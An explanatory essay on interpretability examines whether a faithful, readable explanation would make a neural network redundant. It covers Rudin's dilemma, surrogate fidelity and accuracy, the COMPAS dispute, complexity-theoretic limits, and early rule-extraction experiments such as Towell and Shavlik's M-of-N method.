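# Does successful interpretability make the neural network itself unnecessary?

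## The argument that a full explanation would replace the network

Interpretability research is the study of how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of it concerns neural networks, the kind of model behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI. An old question in the field is whether people would still have a use for a network if they could write out everything it had learned in a form they could both read and run.

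A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the last layer gives the output. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown and not built. Someone who has the network's file can look up every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, and still not know why the network gives the answers it does.

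In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, if a company keeps it secret, or both. The common remedy is to fit a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to the black box's outputs and present it as the explanation. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), the field accepts decision trees, if-then rules and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) as readable. A surrogate for a bank's credit model might consist of the rule that people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

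### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin thinks this remedy cannot work. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original, and "one would not need the original model in the first place, only the explanation". So for a model that really is a black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

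The first half needs more than faithfulness. A printout of all the weights is perfectly faithful and explains nothing, so the argument has to be about an explanation that is faithful, readable and complete enough to run on new inputs. (Some philosophers deny that the original becomes redundant even then.)

The second half of the argument depends on whether anyone can tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong. If a loan officer knew that a surrogate failed only for applicants under 21, she could rely on it for everybody else. Rudin herself stresses that people cannot know whether the explanation in front of them is one of the correct ones. The argument also depends on what the explanation is used for. In a later tutorial, *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) grant that explanations of black boxes are not always useless, since one sometimes makes it clear that a network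 misclassified an object because it was responding to a completely different part of the image. Such an explanation is very incomplete, but a single true observation is enough to find a fault. Ruling faults out requires a nearly complete explanation. The second half is therefore strong against offering a surrogate as assurance that a network works, and much weaker against using one to look for faults.

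Rudin concluded that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and train readable models from the start. High-stakes decisions here are those in bail, parole, medicine and lending, where a single error can do lasting harm, unlike low-stakes uses such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model with the same performance exists. She also proposed a weaker rule requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task.

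Her claim that making a model readable usually sacrifices little accuracy is narrower and mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables with interpretable columns such as age or number of prior arrests. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but argues that designers can build some readability into image networks too. She had never met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, though she allowed that one could exist. She does not discuss general-purpose language models, which take in raw text and do tasks that nobody listed in advance, so applying the dilemma to them requires separate evidence.

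### Fidelity, accuracy and what the surrogate is for

The 90% in the argument measures agreement with the network. It is silent on how often the surrogate is right about the world. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote the two quantities side by side. Let X be the set of test cases, h(x) the correct output for case x, f_N(x) the network's output and f_R(x) the output of the rules that someone has extracted from the network. Then:

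fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Researchers at the time wanted the rules extracted from a network to have both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou pointed out that these goals conflict wherever the network makes a mistake. In such a case, the rules can copy the error, which lowers accuracy, or give the correct answer, which lowers fidelity. An algorithm from his own group produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another, and the group had not worked out which setting to prefer.

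He answered that it depends on the purpose. Someone who extracts rules *using* a network wants a good readable model, and the network is only a tool for getting one, so they should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who extracts rules *for* a network wants to learn how the network works, so they should care about fidelity and ignore accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the network are unwelcome in the second case, because they no longer describe it.

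An example with two output classes shows how loosely the two numbers hang together. Take 100 test cases. The network gets 95 right and 5 wrong, and the surrogate disagrees with it on 10. With only two possible answers, whenever they disagree exactly one of them is right. Let d be the number of disagreements that fall on the network's 5 errors. On those d cases the surrogate gains a correct answer, and on the other 10 − d it loses one:

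surrogate's correct answers = 95 − (10 − d) + d = 85 + 2d

Since d can be anything from 0 to 5, the surrogate's accuracy can lie anywhere from 85% to 95%. The same sum for other levels of fidelity, with the network still at 95%, gives these ranges:

| Fidelity | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 92% | 98% |
| 95% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 85% | 95% |
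| 80% | 75% | 85% |

A surrogate that is right about everything has a fidelity of only 95%, and raising its fidelity to 100% lowers its accuracy to the network's. The best surrogate in the 90% row is as accurate as the network, so it is just as good as a replacement. But it reaches 95% accuracy only by disagreeing with the network on every case the network gets wrong, so anyone who studied it to find out where the network fails would see none of the failures.

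All these percentages also depend on the input distribution, meaning which kinds of inputs a model receives and how often. A surrogate with 99% fidelity on last year's loan applications could still be wrong about every application of some rare type, because rare cases barely affect the average.

### The same outputs from different workings: the COMPAS dispute

An explanation could match every output of the network without showing how the network produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe (now equivant), which owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

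The dispute goes back to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods article behind a 2016 news investigation. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression used race, age, sex, criminal record, the current charge and later offending to predict whether COMPAS would rate a person above "low" risk. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The regression is in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, and Rudin objects that ProPublica took it for a description of what COMPAS computes.

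In these data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce scores that the real formula derives from the other two. Rudin imagines a surrogate that predicts a person's arrest "because they are black". It could imitate the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe a formula that has no race term. Something like this could happen by accident if COMPAS scores vary with age along a curve while the surrogate sorts people into three broad age bands, as ProPublica's did. The surrogate would then get the effect of age slightly wrong, and its race term would make up for part of the error.

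In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) examined how COMPAS scores depend on age and race. According to the company's published formula, the score falls with age in a straight line, so the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but they lie on a bent one. The researchers subtracted this age effect and used four standard methods to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the best method's typical error was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it, and the differences for the other three methods were just as small. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are accounted for.

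This reconstruction settles less than it may seem to, because it is also a surrogate fitted from outside, like ProPublica's. Rudin and colleagues had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use that feed into the scores, and they say that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. Adding race lowered the error slightly every time, but models with and without race fit the scores almost equally well, so a good fit cannot establish whether COMPAS ignores race. Their claim about the shape of the age effect has more support. Northpointe answered that the formula in its guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this as a sign that the curve is real.

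COMPAS is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network. Rudin herself says that it is a black box only because it is secret, and that it would be readable if published. (The risk score has six inputs, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. Most of the 137 inputs often attributed to it belong to a separate assessment of defendants' needs.) One of ProPublica's findings also holds however the formula works, because it only compares scores with outcomes. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants above low risk and 23% of the white ones.

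Researchers call the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the steps the network actually takes. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in order, so no one can tell from a sorted list which one ran. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) worries about this because two mechanisms that agree on the usual inputs may behave differently on unusual ones. In a small demonstration, which he calls very preliminary, he trained a readable stand-in for a network layer that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the stand-in memorised it, using a component devoted to that input alone, although the layer itself had not memorised it.

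A stricter test also compares the intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. Olah makes the same point about sorting, arguing that two algorithms that must hold the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same.

### Two meanings of "unnecessary"

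"Unnecessary" can mean that nobody needs to *run* the network any longer, because a readable version extracted from the trained network now does the job. It can also mean that nobody ever needed to *train* it, because a readable model fitted directly to the data would have done as well.

The dilemma by itself supports only the weaker claim that the network no longer needs to run. Training the network may have been the only way to find a faithful explanation of it. Rudin has a separate argument for the stronger claim that nobody needed to train one. She calls the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set. When data are finite, this set is often large, and a large and varied set of accurate models probably includes a readable one. She gives this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, but grants that they can be hard to find. She also accepts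 that black boxes can be useful during research, for instance to show what level of performance a readable model should aim for.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules, a decision tree or a finite-state machine (a set of states with rules for moving between them). If the rules are as accurate as the network, nobody needs to run the network on that task. To test whether training the network was necessary, researchers fit a readable model directly to the data and compare it with one built with the network's help, often by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Scientists can also extract a single formula or concept from a network and use it on its own, which replaces the network for that purpose even if much of the network remains unexplained.

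Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every network of a given type, and it can establish whether a short, faithful description of such networks must exist. Researchers can test the first half of the dilemma directly through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. In a very small network, they might recover the entire algorithm, write it as a short program and run that instead.

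Researchers can explain only parts of large language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, each meant to represent one concept. A replacement model is a copy of a network in which researchers have swapped some parts for more readable ones. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, does this with one type of layer in a language model. If the copy performs worse than the original, the drop roughly measures how much the explanation leaves out. Even if the copy performed just as well, Olah's worry would remain, because the copy might reach the same outputs by different steps.

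The second half of the dilemma is about oversight, meaning people, or tools they trust, checking a model's behaviour and acting on what they find. The cleanest evidence comes from models in which researchers have planted a flaw. The explanations are incomplete, but the researchers know what the flaw is, so they can measure how often auditors find it and whether the explanations help. Companies can also attach a white-box monitor, which reads a model's activations as well as its text, to a system in public use. If it caught problems that a text-only monitor missed, that would show that a partial explanation is worth having. A lack of detections would be much harder to interpret, because nobody has a list of the flaws in a deployed model.

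## What logic and mathematics say about faithful explanations

Rudin's argument is easier to test as a list of separate premises:

1. A faithful explanation gives the same output as the network on every input.
2. People can read a faithful explanation and use it to work out the output for a new input.
3. People who can do that no longer need the network.
4. An explanation that is not faithful gives the wrong output for some inputs.
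5. An explanation that is wrong for some inputs gives people no assurance about the network.

It follows that an explanation either makes the network unnecessary or gives no assurance about it.

Premises 1 and 4 only spell out what "faithful" means when it refers to outputs. Premise 3, that a readable model that perfectly reproduced the black box would remove the need for it, is nearly as hard to dispute. The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), even though he defends surrogates against Rudin. Someone might keep the network because it runs faster or to train it further, but they would not need it for its answers.

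The printout of the weights is a counterexample to premise 2 as stated. At most, each network has *some* faithful explanation that people can read, and somebody would still have to find it and confirm that it is faithful. Mathematicians and computer scientists have results on whether such explanations exist and how hard they are to find and check. Most of the answer to premise 5 comes instead from philosophy of science and elementary probability.

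### One majority vote in five languages

Suppose a motion passes if at least 11 of 21 committee members vote yes. A single artificial neuron can compute the result. It counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, multiplies every vote by a weight of 1, adds them up, subtracts 11, and outputs "passed" if the total is zero or more. The rule "at least 11 of 21" is a complete and faithful explanation of this neuron.

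Now suppose the reader accepts only plain and/or rules. Each rule lists some members who must have voted yes, and perhaps some who must have voted no. The motion passes if any rule on the list applies. A faithful list needs 352,716 rules.

- Every rule has to require at least 11 yes votes. If a rule required only 10, it would apply to the vote in which those 10 members say yes and everyone else says no, and it would pass a motion that had failed.
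- Take any vote with exactly 11 yeses. The motion passes, so some rule must apply. That rule requires at least 11 yeses and only 11 members voted yes, so it must name exactly those 11.
- Two different groups of 11 therefore cannot share a rule. The list needs one rule for each possible group, and there are 21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716 groups.

Reading one rule every ten seconds would take 980 hours. A decision tree is no better. Every path that ends in "passed" is an and/or rule of the same kind, so the tree needs at least 352,716 such paths and, by symmetry, at least as many that end in "failed". The description is much smaller if branches can merge again, which gives what computer scientists call a decision diagram. All the routes that have counted, say, 4 yeses and 3 noes can then meet at a single point, and 121 points are enough (0 to 10 yeses combined with 0 to 10 noes).

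| Language | Size of a faithful description |
|---|---|
| "At least M of N" rules | 1 rule |
| Weighted sum with a threshold | 21 weights and 1 threshold |
| Decision diagram with merging branches | 121 decision points |
| Plain and/or rules | 352,716 rules |
| Decision tree | 705,432 endings |

Guidotti and colleagues count trees, if-then rules and linear models as readable, but here the linear model fits on one line and the tree would fill many books. A researcher who tried to extract rules built from "and" and "or" would probably conclude that this neuron was too complicated to explain. So a failure to find short rules in one language is weak evidence that a network has no readable explanation. This is one reason rule extractors have long used M-of-N rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines them formally as conditions on how many statements in a list are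 true, and shows that ordinary if-then rules are a special case.

A richer language does not always produce better explanations. Anyone can define a word to mean "whatever this network outputs" and then explain the network perfectly in one word. A new term makes an explanation more readable only if people can understand the term without consulting the network, as they can with "at least 11" because they know how to count.

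### How short a faithful explanation can be

The usual candidate for a measure of length that depends less on the language is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length for every function.

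Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove a limit on explanations. Let f be the function that a model computes, g the function that the explanation computes, and K the Kolmogorov complexity. If

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose g gave the same output as f everywhere. Then the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. But it is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

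Under this theorem, an exact explanation could still be a tiny fraction of the length of the weights, because K(f) does not depend on how many weights there are. Adding a million idle neurons to the voting example would make the file huge but leave the shortest program the same length. Rao writes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly, which is correct only if "the model itself" means its shortest program. The theorem also doesn't show how often an explanation shorter than K(f) fails, since a failure on one input out of billions would satisfy it.

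Nobody can use the theorem to show that a particular large network is beyond explanation, either, since no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program that matches the network would show that it can be compressed, but such a program may exist even if nobody finds it. A short program need not be readable, so a good explanation might well be longer than the shortest program.

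A counting argument does show that functions with no short explanation are extremely common. Rao notes that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer, because there are only that many such programs. The 21 committee members can vote in 2^21 = 2,097,152 different ways, so there are 2^2,097,152 ways of assigning "passed" or "failed" to every possible vote. Programs of up to a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, cover fewer than one in 2^1,097,151 of these. Almost every function of 21 yes/no inputs therefore has no description much shorter than a lookup table. But people train networks on tasks that they expect to have some regularity, not on functions drawn at random, and majority voting is one of the rare functions with a short program. The counting argument cannot show whether the functions that networks learn from text or medical records also have one.

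Allowing small errors can make explanations shorter, though possibly not short enough. Rao considers functions whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change. One can always approximate such a function by dividing each input's range into slices and listing one output for each cell of the resulting grid. With ten slices per input, two inputs give 100 cells and 21 inputs give 10^21. The explanation might have to be that long if nothing better is available. But a function that always returns the same number can be explained in one line, even with 21 inputs.

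Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error. This seems right, because if developers may deploy any model, some models will have no short faithful explanation. But it is a weak objection to a rule about one task, such as lending, where the regulator only needs there to be at least one accurate model that people can read.

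### The cost of finding and checking one

Even when a short, faithful explanation exists, finding it may take too long. In complexity theory, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method. The results below all depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

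M. Golea applied this theory to rule extraction in 1996. According to Zhou, he found that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from trained networks or directly from the data. Because both routes can be intractable, the theory gives no general reason to skip training a network and look for rules in the data, or to prefer going through the network.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one kind of model as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is easier to answer for it. The paper compares decision diagrams (which include trees), single neurons and networks with several layers, assuming that all inputs and outputs are yes or no. Two of its questions are how few inputs would have to change to reverse the output, and which inputs are enough to guarantee it.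 If the committee votes 14 to 7 in favour, four members would have to switch sides to reverse the result, and any 11 of the yes votes guarantee it whatever the other members do. These questions are easy for a single neuron even when the weights differ, because one can rank the inputs by their effect on the sum and start from the top, but they are not easy for networks with several layers.

| Question about a model | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Network with several layers |
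|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of inputs enough to guarantee the output? | fast | fast | co-NP-complete |
| How small can a set be that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every entry other than "fast" means that no fast method exists if P ≠ NP. Networks are worst or joint worst on every question, which agrees with the common view that they are hard to interpret. But some questions are also hard for the "readable" models. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an output is NP-complete even for a decision tree, so someone who can follow every branch of a tree may still be unable to summarise its decisions briefly. "Fast" also means fast relative to the size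 of the model, so a fast method for trees is little help if turning the network into a tree produces 705,432 endings.

Networks are so much harder to explain because they can imitate any logical circuit, as Barceló and colleagues show. To compute "A and B and C", a neuron adds its three inputs, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives 1 only if all three inputs are 1. "Not A" is 1 − A. These parts can be combined into a network that encodes any logic puzzle, and answering questions about the network's behaviour can then be as hard as solving the puzzle.

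Wurm uses the same trick to study how hard it is to check whether a rule extracted from a network holds for every possible input. He builds a network from a logical formula so that its output reaches 1 only if the formula has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then true only if there is no solution, which is hard to decide. Checking a rule is co-NP-complete, for M-of-N rules as well as for simpler ones. This means that a false rule can be disproved with a single input that breaks it, which is quick to check. But a true rule may have no proof much shorter than a search through all the cases, so incomplete explanations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out.

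With 21 yes/no inputs, none of this matters in practice, because a computer can try all 2,097,152 cases within seconds. But with 300 inputs there are about 2 × 10^90 cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Mechanistic interpretability has the same difficulty in another form. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small subset of a network's neurons that produces some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, layered networks that also form part of today's language models. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is switched off. They found that many versions are NP-hard. Many are also hard to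 solve approximately, and limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty.

They also found an easier goal. A quasi-minimal circuit produces the same output as the full network and contains at least one neuron it needs, but it may also include any number of unnecessary ones. One can be found by switching neurons off one at a time until the output changes, then switching the last one back on. This takes at most one run per neuron. The result is less informative than the smallest circuit. The critical neuron is necessary only within this circuit, so the full network might still produce the same output by another route if that neuron were removed.

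### What worst-case results leave open

These hardness results all concern infinite families of networks, and they imply that no fast method works for every network in the family. They cannot show that a particular trained network is hard to explain, because one good explanation is enough for a single network, however it was found. Researchers have already proved properties of particular small trained networks.

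The proofs also use networks constructed to encode logic puzzles rather than trained on data. Trained networks could be much more orderly or just as hard to interpret, and worst-case theorems can't establish which. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation and suggest looking for properties that determine how hard a network is to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a way to find out what is possible without extra assumptions, since little is known about which assumptions would be reasonable. They add that experiments suggest real problems are at least this hard, because current methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that do not behave like the network. These failures could come from hard problems or from immature methods.

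The results make it look unrealistic to hope for a program that can take any network and quickly return its shortest faithful explanation. They don't rule out the less ambitious aims of explaining particular networks, finding explanations that are longer than necessary, or finding explanations that are right most of the time. The last of these aims conflicts with premise 5.

### Whether a false explanation can still give understanding

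Fleisher thinks Rudin and others who share her objection ask too much of explanations. As he reconstructs their argument, surrogates probably cannot provide much understanding because they compute their outputs differently from the network and sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher accepts that surrogates differ in both ways but rejects the inference, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two defects.

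His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature. The law assumes that gas molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for this. Yet students who learn the simple law understand gases better than they did before. Biologists have used even less realistic models, in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, to explain why vampire bats share food with unsuccessful hunters. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

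Fleisher argues that a surrogate can be an idealization of a network, and tests the idea on LIME, a popular method for explaining single outputs. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the network responds, and fits a weighted sum that imitates the network near that input. He finds that this weighted sum has three features of good scientific idealizations. It is simple enough for people to follow. It sets the influence of unimportant inputs to zero, which shows readers that they may ignore them. And it isolates the pattern the reader cares about, such as what a rejected loan applicant could change to get a different answer. He concedes that simplicity alone proves little, because it is easy to write a simple model that is wrong.

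This is a good reply to the claim that an imperfect explanation can never teach anyone anything, but a weaker defence of relying on one. Engineers can use the gas law safely because its limits are, in Fleisher's words, "well-understood": they know at what pressures and temperatures it goes wrong. Everyone who uses the law also knows that molecules interact, so nobody takes the idealization for a fact. Someone who reads in a LIME explanation that an applicant's postcode had zero influence on a decision has no such background knowledge, and can't tell from the zero whether it is a harmless simplification or a serious mistake.

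Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues (2019) saw the same resemblance between surrogates and scientific models but drew the opposite conclusion. He also accepts that the standards for judging other scientific models, including how well they predict, apply to surrogates. By those standards, the record so far is mixed. LIME and SHAP, another method that scores the influence of each input, can pick out different inputs as the most important for the same decision, and people can construct inputs or models that mislead some of these methods. Fleisher allows that successful uses may be rare now and claims only that they are possible in principle.

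So premise 5 is too strong, but something close to it is true. An explanation with errors gives assurance only to the extent that people know where the errors are, or at least how common they are. People studying a network have one advantage over physicists and biologists, which is that they can run the network on any input and compare the result with the explanation. This check works only if the explanation applies to more than one input. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. If that explanation is faithful, other photographs with zebras should get the same label, and one can count how often they do. The paper proves that such checks are impossible unless the explanations compress the data, roughly in the sense that many inputs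 share an explanation. A record of every multiplication the network performed for one photograph would apply to that photograph alone, so there would be nothing to compare it with.

### How much an imperfect surrogate guarantees

Suppose a bank's network must never approve a loan to anyone under 18. The bank has a readable surrogate for the network and knows how often the two disagree. What can it conclude about the network? Pick an input at random from those the bank receives. Let N be the event that the network breaks the rule, S the event that the surrogate breaks it, and D the event that their outputs differ. Either the outputs differ or they do not, so

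P(N) = P(N and not D) + P(N and D).

If the outputs are the same, the network can break the rule only when the surrogate breaks it too, so the first term is at most P(S). The second term is at most P(D), because it counts only some of the disagreements. Therefore

P(N) ≤ P(S) + P(D).

The rate at which the network breaks the rule is at most the rate at which the surrogate breaks it plus the rate at which the two disagree. This bound holds for any rule that depends only on the input and the output. The surrogate does not have to resemble the network inside, so even an explanation with no mechanistic faithfulness can support such a guarantee.

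Suppose the bank reads through the surrogate and finds that it never approves a minor, and tests show that it disagrees with the network on 2% of applications. The network can then break the rule only where the two disagree, so on at most 2% of applications. This is a counterexample to premise 5, since an explanation known to be wrong 2% of the time has still given information about the network. But the information is weak, because it allows up to 20,000 violations in a million applications. Nobody can lower that bound without knowing more about the disagreements, since every one of them might be a loan to a minor. That might be acceptable for an online advertising system, but it would be a scandal for a bank.

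A better surrogate would lower the figure, but showing that it is better would take more testing. If two models agree on n randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in n cases overall. To lower the bound to one violation in a million, the bank would need about three million test cases with no disagreements.

The bank may not need the surrogate at all, since it could take the same test cases and count directly how often the network approves a minor. On any set of cases, this count can never exceed the bound, and it will often be far lower. Using a surrogate makes more sense when outputs take a lot of work to judge. For example, to test directly whether a medical system recommends dangerous treatments, a doctor would have to assess every recommendation. With a surrogate, doctors could study its rules once, and a computer could then compare the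 surrogate's outputs with the system's.

The figures hold only for the input distribution they were measured on. Suppose all the disagreements come from one type of applicant, who made up 2% of last year's applications. If that type grows to 30% of applications, the rate of disagreement rises to 30%, and the bound becomes 300,000 violations in a million. The inequality is still true, but the new rate has to replace the old 2%. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an explanation of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials. This omission would do little harm in North America but a good deal in Australia. They conclude that people may have to measure faithfulness again in each new setting.

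The bank can sometimes calculate in advance the most often that the surrogate and the network could disagree. If it knows that no input will become more than five times as likely as it was during testing, disagreements can become at most five times as common, or 10% here. No such limit exists for inputs that never came up in testing, and surrogates have failed on new inputs in experiments. Nor does one exist when people choose their inputs to exploit the network, since an applicant who discovers one type of application that it wrongly approves can submit only that type.

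The bank can avoid the problem of shifting inputs if it is certain that the surrogate obeys the rule on every possible input, not just the ones it has tested. It can then run both models on each application and send every disagreement to a loan officer. When the models agree, the network's output obeys the rule because it is the same as the surrogate's. A loan officer therefore reviews every violation, however the applications change, and a shift affects only the officers' workload, which starts at 20,000 reviews per million applications. But the surrogate alone would have given the same answer in the other 980,000 cases, so the network only helps by identifying which applications to review.

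## Experiments on extracting rules from small networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on extracting rules from trained networks in which signals run only from input to output. It counts 81 distinct methods, the earliest from S. I. Gallant's *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988). All but three of the methods aim to explain the whole network, which is the kind of explanation that, by Rudin's argument, would make the network unnecessary.

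### Reading the weights or querying the network

Some methods go through the network one unit (artificial neuron) at a time and work out from the weights what switches it on. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, gives the example of a unit with five yes/no inputs, A to E, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. It switches on if the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely:

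- A and B and C
- A and B and not E
- A and C and not E

If A, B and C are all "yes", the sum is 14, and a "yes" on E only lowers it to 10. Input D never matters. After finding rules for every unit, the extractor combines them, replacing each mention of a hidden unit (one between the input and the output) with the conditions that switch it on. This method works well only if every unit is nearly always fully on or fully off, but Craven notes that hidden units often take values in between.

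Other methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs and look for rules that fit, without using the weights. This works with any model, but the rules may be wrong for untested inputs.

Long lists of rules were a problem from the start. A rule can require a "yes" on an input, require a "no" or ignore the input, so n inputs allow 3^n different rules. For a single unit, the sign of each weight eliminates one of these options, but that still leaves 2^n. In 1988 Saito and Nakano queried a medical diagnosis network and kept only rules with at most four conditions. They still got more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs, as Towell and Shavlik pointed out in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993).

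### Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that such lists often restate one simple condition many times. The three rules above, for instance, amount to "A, and at least two of B, C and not E". They designed a method to search for rules of this form directly.

They built each network from textbook rules about DNA instead of starting with random weights, trained it on examples and then turned the trained network back into rules. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The textbook rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, so they got half right. The other task was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The textbook rules were right 61% of the time on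 this task.

The extraction has six steps:

1. Sort the weights coming into each unit into groups of similar size.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete any group that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or that never does so on a training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, to repair the damage from the earlier steps.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
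6. Where possible, simplify the rule to "at least M of these N".

A unit might have a threshold of 11, four incoming weights near 1.1 and three near 6.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to about 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large weights alone add up to about 12.2, which is above it. The small weights therefore never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 inputs with large weights".

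On new promoter sequences, the extracted rules did about as well as the network. They made significantly fewer errors than three methods that learned or revised rules without a network, including C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. On splice junctions, the error rates of the network, the extracted rules and C4.5 did not differ significantly.

The extracted rules gave the same output as the network on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction ones. But on the training examples the network got wrong, the rules matched its output only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The rules would therefore be more useful for replacing the network than for understanding its mistakes.

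The promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and the method reduced it to nine rules, fewer than the 14 textbook rules it started from. A search for plain and/or rules produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and these were less accurate. The nine rules are still not easy to read, and Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky". One of them adds 3.8 points for each DNA letter that matches a first pattern and 3.0 for each match with a second, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and requires a total above 10.

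The method relies on weights that fall into groups, as they tend to do when a network starts out as a set of rules. To use it on ordinary networks, Craven trained them with a penalty that pulls weights towards one another. He tested this on a larger set of promoters and on NETtalk, here the task of predicting the stress pattern of English words from their spelling.

| | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
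| Network's accuracy | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| Extracted rules' accuracy | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Extracted rules' fidelity | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy of a C4.5 tree trained on the data | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 rules trained on the data | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| Size of the extracted rules | 17.5 rules, 662 conditions | 8.2 rules, 120 conditions |
| Size of the C4.5 rules | 233.5 rules, 467 conditions | 23.2 rules, 47 conditions |

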